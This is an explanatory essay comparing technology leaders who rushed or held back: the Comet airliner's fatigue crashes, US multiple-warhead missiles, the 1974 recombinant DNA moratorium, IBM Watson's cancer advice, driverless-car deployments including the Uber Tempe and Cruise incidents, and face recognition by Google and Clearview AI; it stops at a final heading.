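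British and international rules required an airliner's cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent damage, and to be designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5 times its working pressure and tested it to twice. The company believed that a cabin that survived the test would never fail from fatigue in normal service, and the Air Registration Board, which set the safety requirements for British airliners, agreed. De Havilland expected each cabin to last for 10,000 flights, but it didn't set out to test that expectation until July 1953, when the Comet had been carrying passengers for 14 months.

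### Why the fatigue test gave the wrong answer

For this test de Havilland reused the front section of a cabin from its earlier strength tests. It had already pressurised the section about 2,000 times, and did so about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window in September 1953. The safety margin looked enormous because no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights when the test began.

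By then one Comet had already broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta, on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian court blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another broke up in good weather near the island of Elba, killing 35, and on 8 April a third fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate and asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the state research centre at Farnborough, to find the cause.

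The centre's director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff put a Comet in a large tank, filled the tank and cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight. If they had used air, a failure would have been like a 500-pound bomb exploding and would have destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without blowing apart, and engineers could see where the split began. The cabin failed at the corner of a window, after far fewer cycles than de Havilland's test had suggested.

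| Cabin | Earlier test at twice working pressure? | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | About 18,000 |
| Aircraft in the Farnborough tank | No | 3,060 (1,230 in service, 1,830 in the tank) |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | No | 900 |

Farnborough's measurements put the stress at the edge of a window corner at about 43,000 psi in normal flight. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin and so missed the peak. At double pressure, the peak would in theory have been 86,000 psi, well above the roughly 65,000 at which the alloy breaks. The metal didn't break because it first stretched permanently, which passed some of the load to the metal around it.

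When the engineers released the pressure, most of the skin sprang back to its old size, but the small stretched areas were now slightly too large for their space, so the surrounding metal squeezed them. At the next pressurisation, the pull at the corner first had to cancel this squeeze, so the peak stress was lower than in a new cabin. If the squeeze was 15,000 psi, the peak in normal flight would fall from 43,000 psi to 28,000 psi. The strength test, which was meant to prove the cabin safe, therefore made that one specimen last much longer than any Comet in service.

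The court called this at least a partial explanation. De Havilland had also closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses there. Experience also suggested that, among cabins built to the same drawings, the most durable might last at least nine times as long as the weakest, so even 3,060 cycles in one cabin did not guarantee the same life in another.

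### Could de Havilland have known?

At the inquiry nobody accused de Havilland of wilfully taking risks, and the court declined to blame it. The company had followed accepted engineering practice and exceeded every country's requirements. According to the court, nobody had realised until about mid-1952 that pressure cabins needed protection against fatigue beyond the usual strength rules.

This is a good but imperfect defence of the decision to start service in May 1952, because engineers already knew about fatigue in general. Several airliners' wings had failed unexpectedly early, and by 1951 repeated-loading tests of wings were accepted practice. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened his case with Nevil Shute's 1948 novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that an airliner will crash from metal fatigue. But engineers had not thought that fatigue could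 make a cabin fail within a thousand flights.

The defence is weaker for 1953. R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that an earlier overload might lengthen the specimen's life. He thought the result was so far above what the Comet needed that the effect didn't matter. The court found that reasonable given what people knew then, but the company knew of a source of error and had no estimate of its size. Since 1956, British rules have required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

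The decision that looks most like haste was to resume passenger flights after the Elba crash. BOAC had stopped its Comet services at once, and a committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board looked for causes. It thought fire was the most likely and ordered dozens of changes to the aircraft. The committee had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, because de Havilland's engineers still relied on the 18,000 cycles. On 5 March the government's Air Safety Board admitted that no satisfactory cause had been found but saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions". Comets carried passengers again from 23 March, and the Naples crash followed 16 days later.

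The board had in effect asked for a reason to keep the aircraft grounded, when it might have asked for evidence that it was safe. De Havilland would have lost little of its lead by waiting longer, since Boeing's prototype had not yet flown. But waiting would have helped only if somebody had used the time well. The front of the Elba cabin reached Farnborough on 15 April, and the piece that showed where the break had begun was recovered from the seabed even later. Hall ordered the tank test largely because two aircraft had failed in the same way, and he might not have thought of it after only one crash.

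### What Boeing and Douglas gained

American manufacturers learned from the Comet before it had carried any passengers. According to AirlineRatings' *History Of The Magnificent DC-8*, Wellwood Beall, Boeing's engineering chief, saw one in England in 1950 and concluded that airlines would switch to jets. Boeing committed $16 million to a prototype in 1952, mainly because it hoped to sell tankers to the Air Force. The prototype first flew on 15 July 1954, while investigators at Farnborough were still studying the Comet crashes.

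So the crashes didn't prompt Boeing to build a jet, but Boeing had four years to use the findings before its airliner, the 707, entered service. The Comet's designers had relied on "safe life", which means replacing or repairing a part before it is old enough to fail. Boeing's designers assumed that parts would crack and gave the structure other ways to carry the load, an approach called "fail-safe". According to Periscope Film's description of a film of the tests, Boeing engineers dropped guillotine blades through sections of 707 fuselage until they had a design that kept the cuts from spreading. Boeing probably drew on its own earlier work too. Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957) stresses the experience the company had gained from building jet bombers since 1948.

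The British findings were also public, so De Havilland's rivals learned from them with little loss of their own. The research continued for years. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reported tests on another of several Comet fuselages set aside for testing.

Douglas, which dominated the airliner business, committed to its own jet, the DC-8, only about a year after Boeing's prototype flew. To catch up, it skipped the prototype stage, and AirlineRatings blames that choice for faults that were expensive to fix and lost Douglas sales. De Havilland was first again in October 1958, when its redesigned Comet 4 opened transatlantic jet service three weeks before the 707 entered service. That lead made little difference, as the 707 and the DC-8 took most of the early orders. Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet* puts the total number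 of Comets built at 114.

The accidents probably explain much of de Havilland's loss of that market, but perhaps not all of it. The 707 carried far more passengers than the Comet 4, which mattered greatly to airlines. Without the crashes, de Havilland might have sold many more small jets between 1954 and 1958 and still lost the market to a larger jet.

### Why multiple warheads favour striking first

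A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile. After the rocket burns out, a small powered platform called a bus adjusts its course several times and releases one warhead after each adjustment, so the warheads fall on different targets.

The effect on a nuclear balance is simple arithmetic. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 1,000 destroys about 600 silos. Its own silos are then empty, and the other country still has about 400 missiles.

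If each missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can fire 667 missiles and aim two warheads at every silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The attack destroys about 840 missiles, leaving the victim with about 160 and the attacker with 333. More generally, if a missile carries *m* warheads, each with a chance *p* of destroying a different silo, it destroys *m* × *p* missiles on average. When *m* × *p* exceeds one, the attacker destroys more missiles than it uses.

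The danger exists even if no one wants a war, because in a crisis each government knows that its missiles are most useful before the other side fires, and that the other government knows this too. Real arsenals were less vulnerable than the ones in this example, because both countries also had submarines that an attacker couldn't find.

### An American lead of about five years

The United States first flew missiles with MIRVs in August 1968 and deployed them in 1970 on Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads. The original argument for MIRVs was that more warheads could overwhelm the anti-missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The Soviet Union was also fast overtaking the United States in number of missiles, and MIRVs let Washington add warheads without adding missiles.

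American officials disagreed about the size of their lead. In 1969 the Pentagon argued that a large Soviet missile with three warheads was already nearly equivalent to a MIRV. The CIA correctly doubted this because the Soviets could not aim the warheads separately. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped that MIRVs would restore American superiority, and misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move. The Soviets tested their own MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them around 1975, in each case about five years after the United States.

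State Department officials who wanted to ban multiple-warhead missiles lost to opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. When the two governments exchanged proposals in April 1970, the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but only with inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union had always refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither government could have expected the other to accept its proposal.

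The arms agreements of May 1972 limited anti-missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but set no limit on warheads per missile. The US government's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) presented this as a success: "we are stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own." The tight limits on defences largely removed the original reason for MIRVs, but Arms Control Wonk (2016) notes that the arms race continued at the same pace.

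The United States pioneered multiple-warhead technology, but in time it did more for Soviet land-based missiles than for American ones. The Soviet missiles were bigger, so once their designers had mastered the bus, each could carry more or heavier warheads than an American missile. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's history, judges that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles of this kind could have destroyed the American land-based force in a surprise attack. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* dates that danger to the early 1980s.

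Kissinger came close to admitting this. At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, he said he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" when making his decisions in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) treats this as the closest he ever came to second-guessing his record on arms control.

### Would the Soviet Union have matched American restraint?

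People who regret MIRVs usually assume that the Soviets would have held back if the Americans had, and there are some reasons to think so. Nobody would trust such a complicated device without flight tests, and each country could watch the other's tests from a distance, so a ban on testing would have needed few or no inspectors. Vannevar Bush had made the same point about the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviets were also years behind, so an early ban would have spared them a period of inferiority.

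The best time for a test ban was in the months before the first flight in August 1968. After that, the United States had tested multiple-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union had not, so a ban would have fixed the American advantage in place. Four days after the flight, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson called off the arms talks he had been about to announce. Postponing the tests would have kept a ban possible, but no one would have negotiated it that autumn.

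The Soviets showed little sign of eagerness in the talks either. In December 1970, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Moscow proposed dealing with defences first and leaving offensive missiles until later, which suited its plans to modernise them. The United States had stopped adding intercontinental missiles by 1967, but the Soviets overtook it and kept building. This is only a partial test of unilateral restraint, because the Soviets were catching up from far behind and could see that the Americans were adding warheads.

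The evidence suggests that a delay would have done the United States little harm, though it leaves uncertain whether the Soviets would have matched American restraint. The Soviets needed five years to follow, American submarines were safe in the meantime, and the United States could have resumed testing as soon as it saw a Soviet test. Nixon and Kissinger gave up that option for a temporary lead in warheads.

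### The biologists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from another organism. Biologists call the result recombinant DNA. He then meant to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That summer his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who taught there, telephoned Berg because he feared that the altered bacteria might escape and carry a tumour virus from person to person.

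Berg thought the risk was small, but after consulting colleagues he found he couldn't show it was zero. He joined the DNA in a test tube but postponed putting it into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, moved recombinant DNA into *E. coli* by a simpler method that many laboratories could copy. They used bacterial DNA rather than a tumour virus, so this was not the experiment Berg had postponed, but they were the first to show that bacteria could copy recombinant DNA. Berg's group might otherwise have shown this first, though Berg still shared a Nobel Prize in 1980.

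The new method made one laboratory's worry a general concern. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give bacteria DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The moratorium had no legal force, but by most accounts researchers observed it.

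In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar on the California coast to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical precautions included sealed cabinets and filtered air. The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for a biological precaution as well, using weakened strains of bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The meeting still advised against the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory security. It relaxed them in later years as the feared hazards did not appear.

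### What made it possible to wait

Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. Most depended on the NIH or a similar public funder abroad, which could withdraw the grants of anyone who ignored the rules. Scientists also wanted the credit that came from publishing, and a result obtained by breaking the moratorium would have been embarrassing to publish. A few companies were interested, but nobody was selling a product.

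The biologists were also asking for much less than stopping MIRVs or keeping the Comet grounded would have required. Their moratorium covered only a few experiments and lasted about seven months before Asilomar. De Havilland, by contrast, had aircraft in service and more on order, and the American government faced an armed adversary whose funding it didn't control.

For these reasons, the moratorium is better evidence about coordination than about what a leader will do alone. Everyone stopped together, so nobody fell behind. Berg did wait alone in 1971, and others took the next big step within two years. He could accept being overtaken because, as an academic, he would keep his job even if he came second.

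Some participants thought the precautions excessive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called for an end to the restrictions. No known epidemic has resulted from the research, which may mean that the precautions worked or that they were never needed. The 1974 signatories had no way to tell whether they were needed, and finding out required only a modest delay of months.

Other critics objected to the organisers' decision to keep biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda and concentrate on laboratory accidents. The narrower agenda made agreement easier, but laboratory safety rules could not restrain the large secret programme that the Soviet government was then setting up to develop biological weapons with the new techniques. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge,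 Massachusetts, reconsidered the question itself and halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, which did not bind private firms. By 1977 several groups were competing to make insulin in bacteria, and one at Boyer's university used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. In September 1978 Genentech announced that it had made human insulin. It had used genes that chemists built from scratch, which were less restricted than natural human genes. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was trying to use the natural gene and had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British biological defence laboratory, to find a secure enough room.

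## Watson in cancer care, driverless cars and face recognition, 2011 to 2026

Leads in AI are harder to judge than de Havilland's, which anyone could check because the company had the only jet airliner in service. Between 2011 and 2026 several companies sold AI products or tested them on public roads, partly because they believed or claimed that they were ahead. Some were ahead at something other than what they were selling, and others had no lead.

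### From a quiz show to a cancer clinic

In February 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and hints. IBM had a real technical lead, because no other system of the time could answer such varied questions so quickly.

Watson held about 200 million pages of text, which it searched for possible answers to each clue. More than a hundred programs then scored the evidence for each answer, for example by checking whether it was the right kind of thing or fitted the dates. IBM had used thousands of old clues with known answers to work out how much weight to give each score. If even the best answer scored poorly, Watson did not press its buzzer.

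IBM chose medicine as the first big market for Watson. In 2012 it began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, on Watson for Oncology, a system to rank possible treatments for a patient.

Recommending cancer treatment was less like answering quiz clues than it seemed. The answer to a clue is nearly always a name or short phrase that already appears in print, so a system can find it by matching text. The best treatment for a particular patient usually isn't written down anywhere. It depends on the patient's other illnesses, earlier drugs and wishes, and experts often disagree about it. On the show, Watson could also draw on thousands of practice questions and didn't have to answer when its confidence score was low. In oncology, results take years to arrive, nobody learns how the same patient would have done on a different drug, and a doctor who enters a case expects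 an answer.

IBM and Sloan Kettering dealt with the lack of agreed answers by making up patient cases. They trained the system on a few of these hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and on the treatments that a few specialists preferred instead of published guidelines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. An invented case is tidy because it contains only what its writer thought relevant. Training this way also passes on the habits of a few doctors at one wealthy hospital to clinics with different patients and budgets.

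Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes a patient who was already bleeding severely, for whom Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Any oncologist would know to avoid this, but a system trained on a small set of invented patients may have had no example of this combination.

### MD Anderson's $62 million

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, started its own Watson project in 2012 for a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), it was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that doctors could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials.

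MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016 after spending $62.1 million. The hospital had never deployed the system, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, and the system could not read current data because nobody had updated it to work with the hospital's new patient-record software. The hospital paid for the project itself, although technology companies often bear the cost of such projects, as Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) notes.

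The university's auditors found that MD Anderson had skirted purchasing rules, as reported in The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all without the board's approval, according to the trade magazine CIO. A hospital that thinks only one supplier has the technology may see little point in following the usual purchasing steps, though the auditors did not give this as the reason.

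The auditors examined only contracts and purchasing, not how well the system worked, though people often cite this audit as proof that Watson failed. A university spokeswoman told Xconomy that the university was still looking for partners for this kind of computing and that IBM could apply (*UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). The audit is good evidence that a customer spent carelessly on a product it believed to be ahead of its time, but the evidence about Watson's advice came from IBM.

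### What IBM knew about the advice

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. The documents were slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division had presented in the summer of 2017. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides recorded that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found unsafe recommendations while IBM was promoting the product to hospitals around the world.

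One of those customers, a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida, complained to IBM executives, according to The Daily Beast: "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision." A hospital could gain from being first to advertise Watson even if its doctors ignored the advice. IBM could therefore sell the product before it worked well, and sales were a poor measure of its quality.

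IBM replied that STAT had described an out-of-date version. HealthExec dates the faults to 2016, and *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) notes that no patients had come to harm. According to Best Practice AI, IBM also said that 230 hospitals used the product, which covered 13 cancers and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. These figures don't show whether patients benefited.

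IBM had some better evidence. According to Cancer Health, studies presented at a large oncology conference in 2017 had impressed researchers. The studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with a panel of doctors. Agreement suggests that Watson avoided gross errors, but it does not show that patients lived longer, and a doctor gains little from a machine that repeats what the panel would have said. IBM's reply may well have been right about the version on sale in 2018, but it does not explain why IBM was selling the 2016 version.

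In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health's data and software to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, for a little over $1 billion, according to press reports. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies for the division. It had a lead in answering quiz questions, but it hurried into cancer treatment advice, where it had no lead and no rival was rushing out a competing product. Researchers elsewhere worked on neural networks, which learn directly from large amounts of data, and these overtook the methods that had won the quiz.

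### Google's slow start with driverless cars

Google began its driverless car project in 2009, years before most car makers took the idea seriously, and could have sold an early version. Around 2012, it lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways but needed a person to watch the road. Cameras inside showed that the employees soon stopped watching, and one turned round at 65 mph to look for a phone charger on the back seat. Google dropped the product and decided to build only cars that needed no human help, which took far longer. It described the episode publicly in 2015.

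The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In March 2018 Waymo announced a plan to add up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars to its service, starting in 2020 and reaching that number by about 2022. It missed that target by a wide margin, and did not open its first driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo was as optimistic in public as its rivals, but it delayed deployment when the technology was late.

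Uber was behind and had more to fear, because its main business might not survive if another company could offer rides without paying drivers. It set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015, six years after Google had started. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Uber's test cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. The ratio is unreliable because companies count interventions differently, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

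### The death in Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar, a term used in the timeline, measures distance with pulses of laser light.

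| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
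| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, too late to steer round; began a one-second pause in which it would not brake |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors worked throughout, but the software discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the classification. The woman was walking steadily across the road, and her positions over three seconds would have been enough to predict where she would be next. After each change, however, the software treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such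 pedestrians.

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that it had begun. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision entirely. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently.

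The NTSB reports that, based on tests of the road surface, the Volvo could have slowed at about 0.92 g. At that rate, a car traveling at 43 mph needs roughly 70 feet to stop, and the woman was about 73 feet away when the pause began. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so even without the pause the car would probably still have hit her, but at perhaps 20 mph or less.

### What Uber had removed

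Volvo sold this model with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. These are Volvo's own results and assume perfect sensors, but Uber had removed this protection without fully replacing it.

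The operator, the remaining safeguard, had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failing to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's light oversight.

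Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but it seldom checked the recordings and never checked those of the operator in the crash. In the recordings it did check, it found enough phone use between April 2017 and February 2018 to dismiss nine people and retrain another nine.

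Uber was following Google and could have learned from its mistakes. Google had said publicly in 2015 that people do not keep watching a car that drives itself well, but Uber then relied on one person to keep watching.

Uber had removed the second operator so that it could test more cars. After the crash, it stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Its engineers had also removed the one-second pause and made the software keep an object's past positions. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reports that passengers in Austin and Atlanta now book rides in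 Waymo's cars through Uber's app.

Uber was behind its competitors, so the Tempe crash provides little evidence of how having a lead affects a developer. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, is harder to classify because it was ahead by one measure.

### Cruise and Waymo with the same permission

On 10 August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected that driverless cars kept getting in the way of its crews. Cruise was running more driverless cars in the city than Waymo and planned to expand to many other cities. Eight days after the vote, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine.

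On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. Few drivers could have avoided the second collision. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over, as it would after a minor accident, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

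Cruise's staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the accident. According to the law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff meant to show the whole video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly. More than a hundred Cruise employees knew by then that the car had dragged the woman. Those in the meetings didn't mention it and relied on the video to show it. Cruise's account to journalists described only the first impact.

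On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented them. Cruise halted its cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That December General Motors gave up on driverless taxis after spending more than $10 billion.

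Cruise lost its permit because it kept silent about the software error. The error alone might have led only to a recall and some weeks off the road. A company that needs a regulator's approval for each new city has a strong motive to play down a bad accident, and that motive grows stronger the faster it plans to expand.

Cruise's position also shows a weakness in judging who is ahead by fleet size, because a company can deploy more cars by being less careful. Waymo received the same permission in the same vote. It had already carried the public without drivers in Arizona for almost three years, and it kept its permits.

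### Waymo and Tesla up to late 2026

Waymo had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It had opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish exact numbers for each city, but Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

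The ride figures are more reliable because companies must file them with the state of California. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove had no passenger aboard.

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 than it would expect from human drivers in the same cities. Its researchers had published the method, with results for fewer miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. The comparison is much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even an ordinary fleet would have had only one or two over that distance. In December 2025 Waymo recalled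 its software because its cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

Tesla has claimed for years to be ahead of Waymo. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. But the products Tesla sold, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, were driver assistance systems that needed the driver to keep watching. Google had abandoned this kind of product. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the federal road safety agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each passenger seat to stop the car if necessary. In January 2026 it started to run some cars without an employee on board.

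In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one per about 700,000 miles for American drivers in general. This comparison is much weaker than Waymo's because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and a human driver is there to correct many of the software's mistakes. During the first months of the Austin service, Tesla also asked the federal agency to keep its descriptions of crashes there confidential.

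Stumpf calls Waymo the clear leader in the United States. That is fair by the test that matters for a driverless taxi, which is carrying the public in large numbers with nobody ready to take over.

Waymo, the leader, is now in more of a hurry. Stumpf cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed people who know the plans, that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. It had taken 17 years to reach 4,000. Waymo has far more evidence than it had in 2018, when it first announced 20,000 cars, so the faster expansion may still be cautious. It also has a rival that began carrying paying passengers in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the new speed is due to the evidence and how much to the rival.

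### The face search that Google and Facebook held back

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built a way to identify people from photographs of their faces and had decided not to release it. He thought it too easy to abuse, and said that as far as he knew it was the only technology that Google had built and then stopped. (Google was later cautious about releasing its language models as well.)

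Facebook was more ambivalent. In 2014 its researchers described a system that could judge whether two photographs showed the same person almost as well as people can. The company used face recognition to suggest friends' names in users' photographs, but never let the public use it to identify strangers. Both companies were leaders, with better technology and more photographs than almost anyone, but neither offered this use, which was the most dangerous.

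Clearview AI, a New York start-up founded in 2017, offered a face search service that others would not. Hamilton (2026) describes how it works in *In re Clearview AI*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. The company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a set of numbers that describe its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns other photographs of that person with links to where they appeared. The links may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

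Clearview AI's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people on security cameras, and the people suing it say it also gave access to political allies. But its main market was the police. Wainer recounts in *Take It at Face Value* that the public learned of the company only in January 2020, when *The New York Times* exposed it.

### Why restraint left an opening

Google's decision removed one supplier, but police forces still wanted to identify the people in their photographs. Other developers could use good methods that university researchers had published, some as free software, and billions of photographs on the open web, many of them on Facebook. By about 2017, a few people with little money could build a face recognition system that would have required a large company in 2011.

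A small company also has less to lose. A scandal over face search could have damaged Google's advertising business or drawn in regulators with power over all its products, whereas Clearview had only one product and no reputation to protect. Google, Facebook and others sent Clearview letters in 2020 demanding that it stop copying their users' photographs, but it continued. Clearview did not depend on public funders or the good opinion of its peers, as the biologists of 1974 had.

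Google's restraint may still have achieved something. The first widely used product of this kind, a Russian service that matched strangers' faces to profiles on a social network, launched in 2016, about five years after Schmidt's remark. That gap is as long as the American lead in multiple-warhead missiles. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because the methods of 2011 were much less accurate. But Google could have offered a crude version to a huge number of people, which would have left legislators even less time to act. Most legislators did not use the time they had. Illinois was an exception. It had required companies to get consent before collecting face data since 2008, and its law has caused Clearview more trouble than any other in America.

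Clearview was the first to combine the components of face recognition for American police, and it then built a lead in data. It did not lead in the science, at least at the start. The company reported having more than 20 billion images when it settled a lawsuit in 2022, and more than 30 billion when it won a British appeal the following year. By March 2025 the figure was over 60 billion, according to the National Law Review, so the database had tripled while the company was fighting in court to keep it.

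### What the courts have done about Clearview

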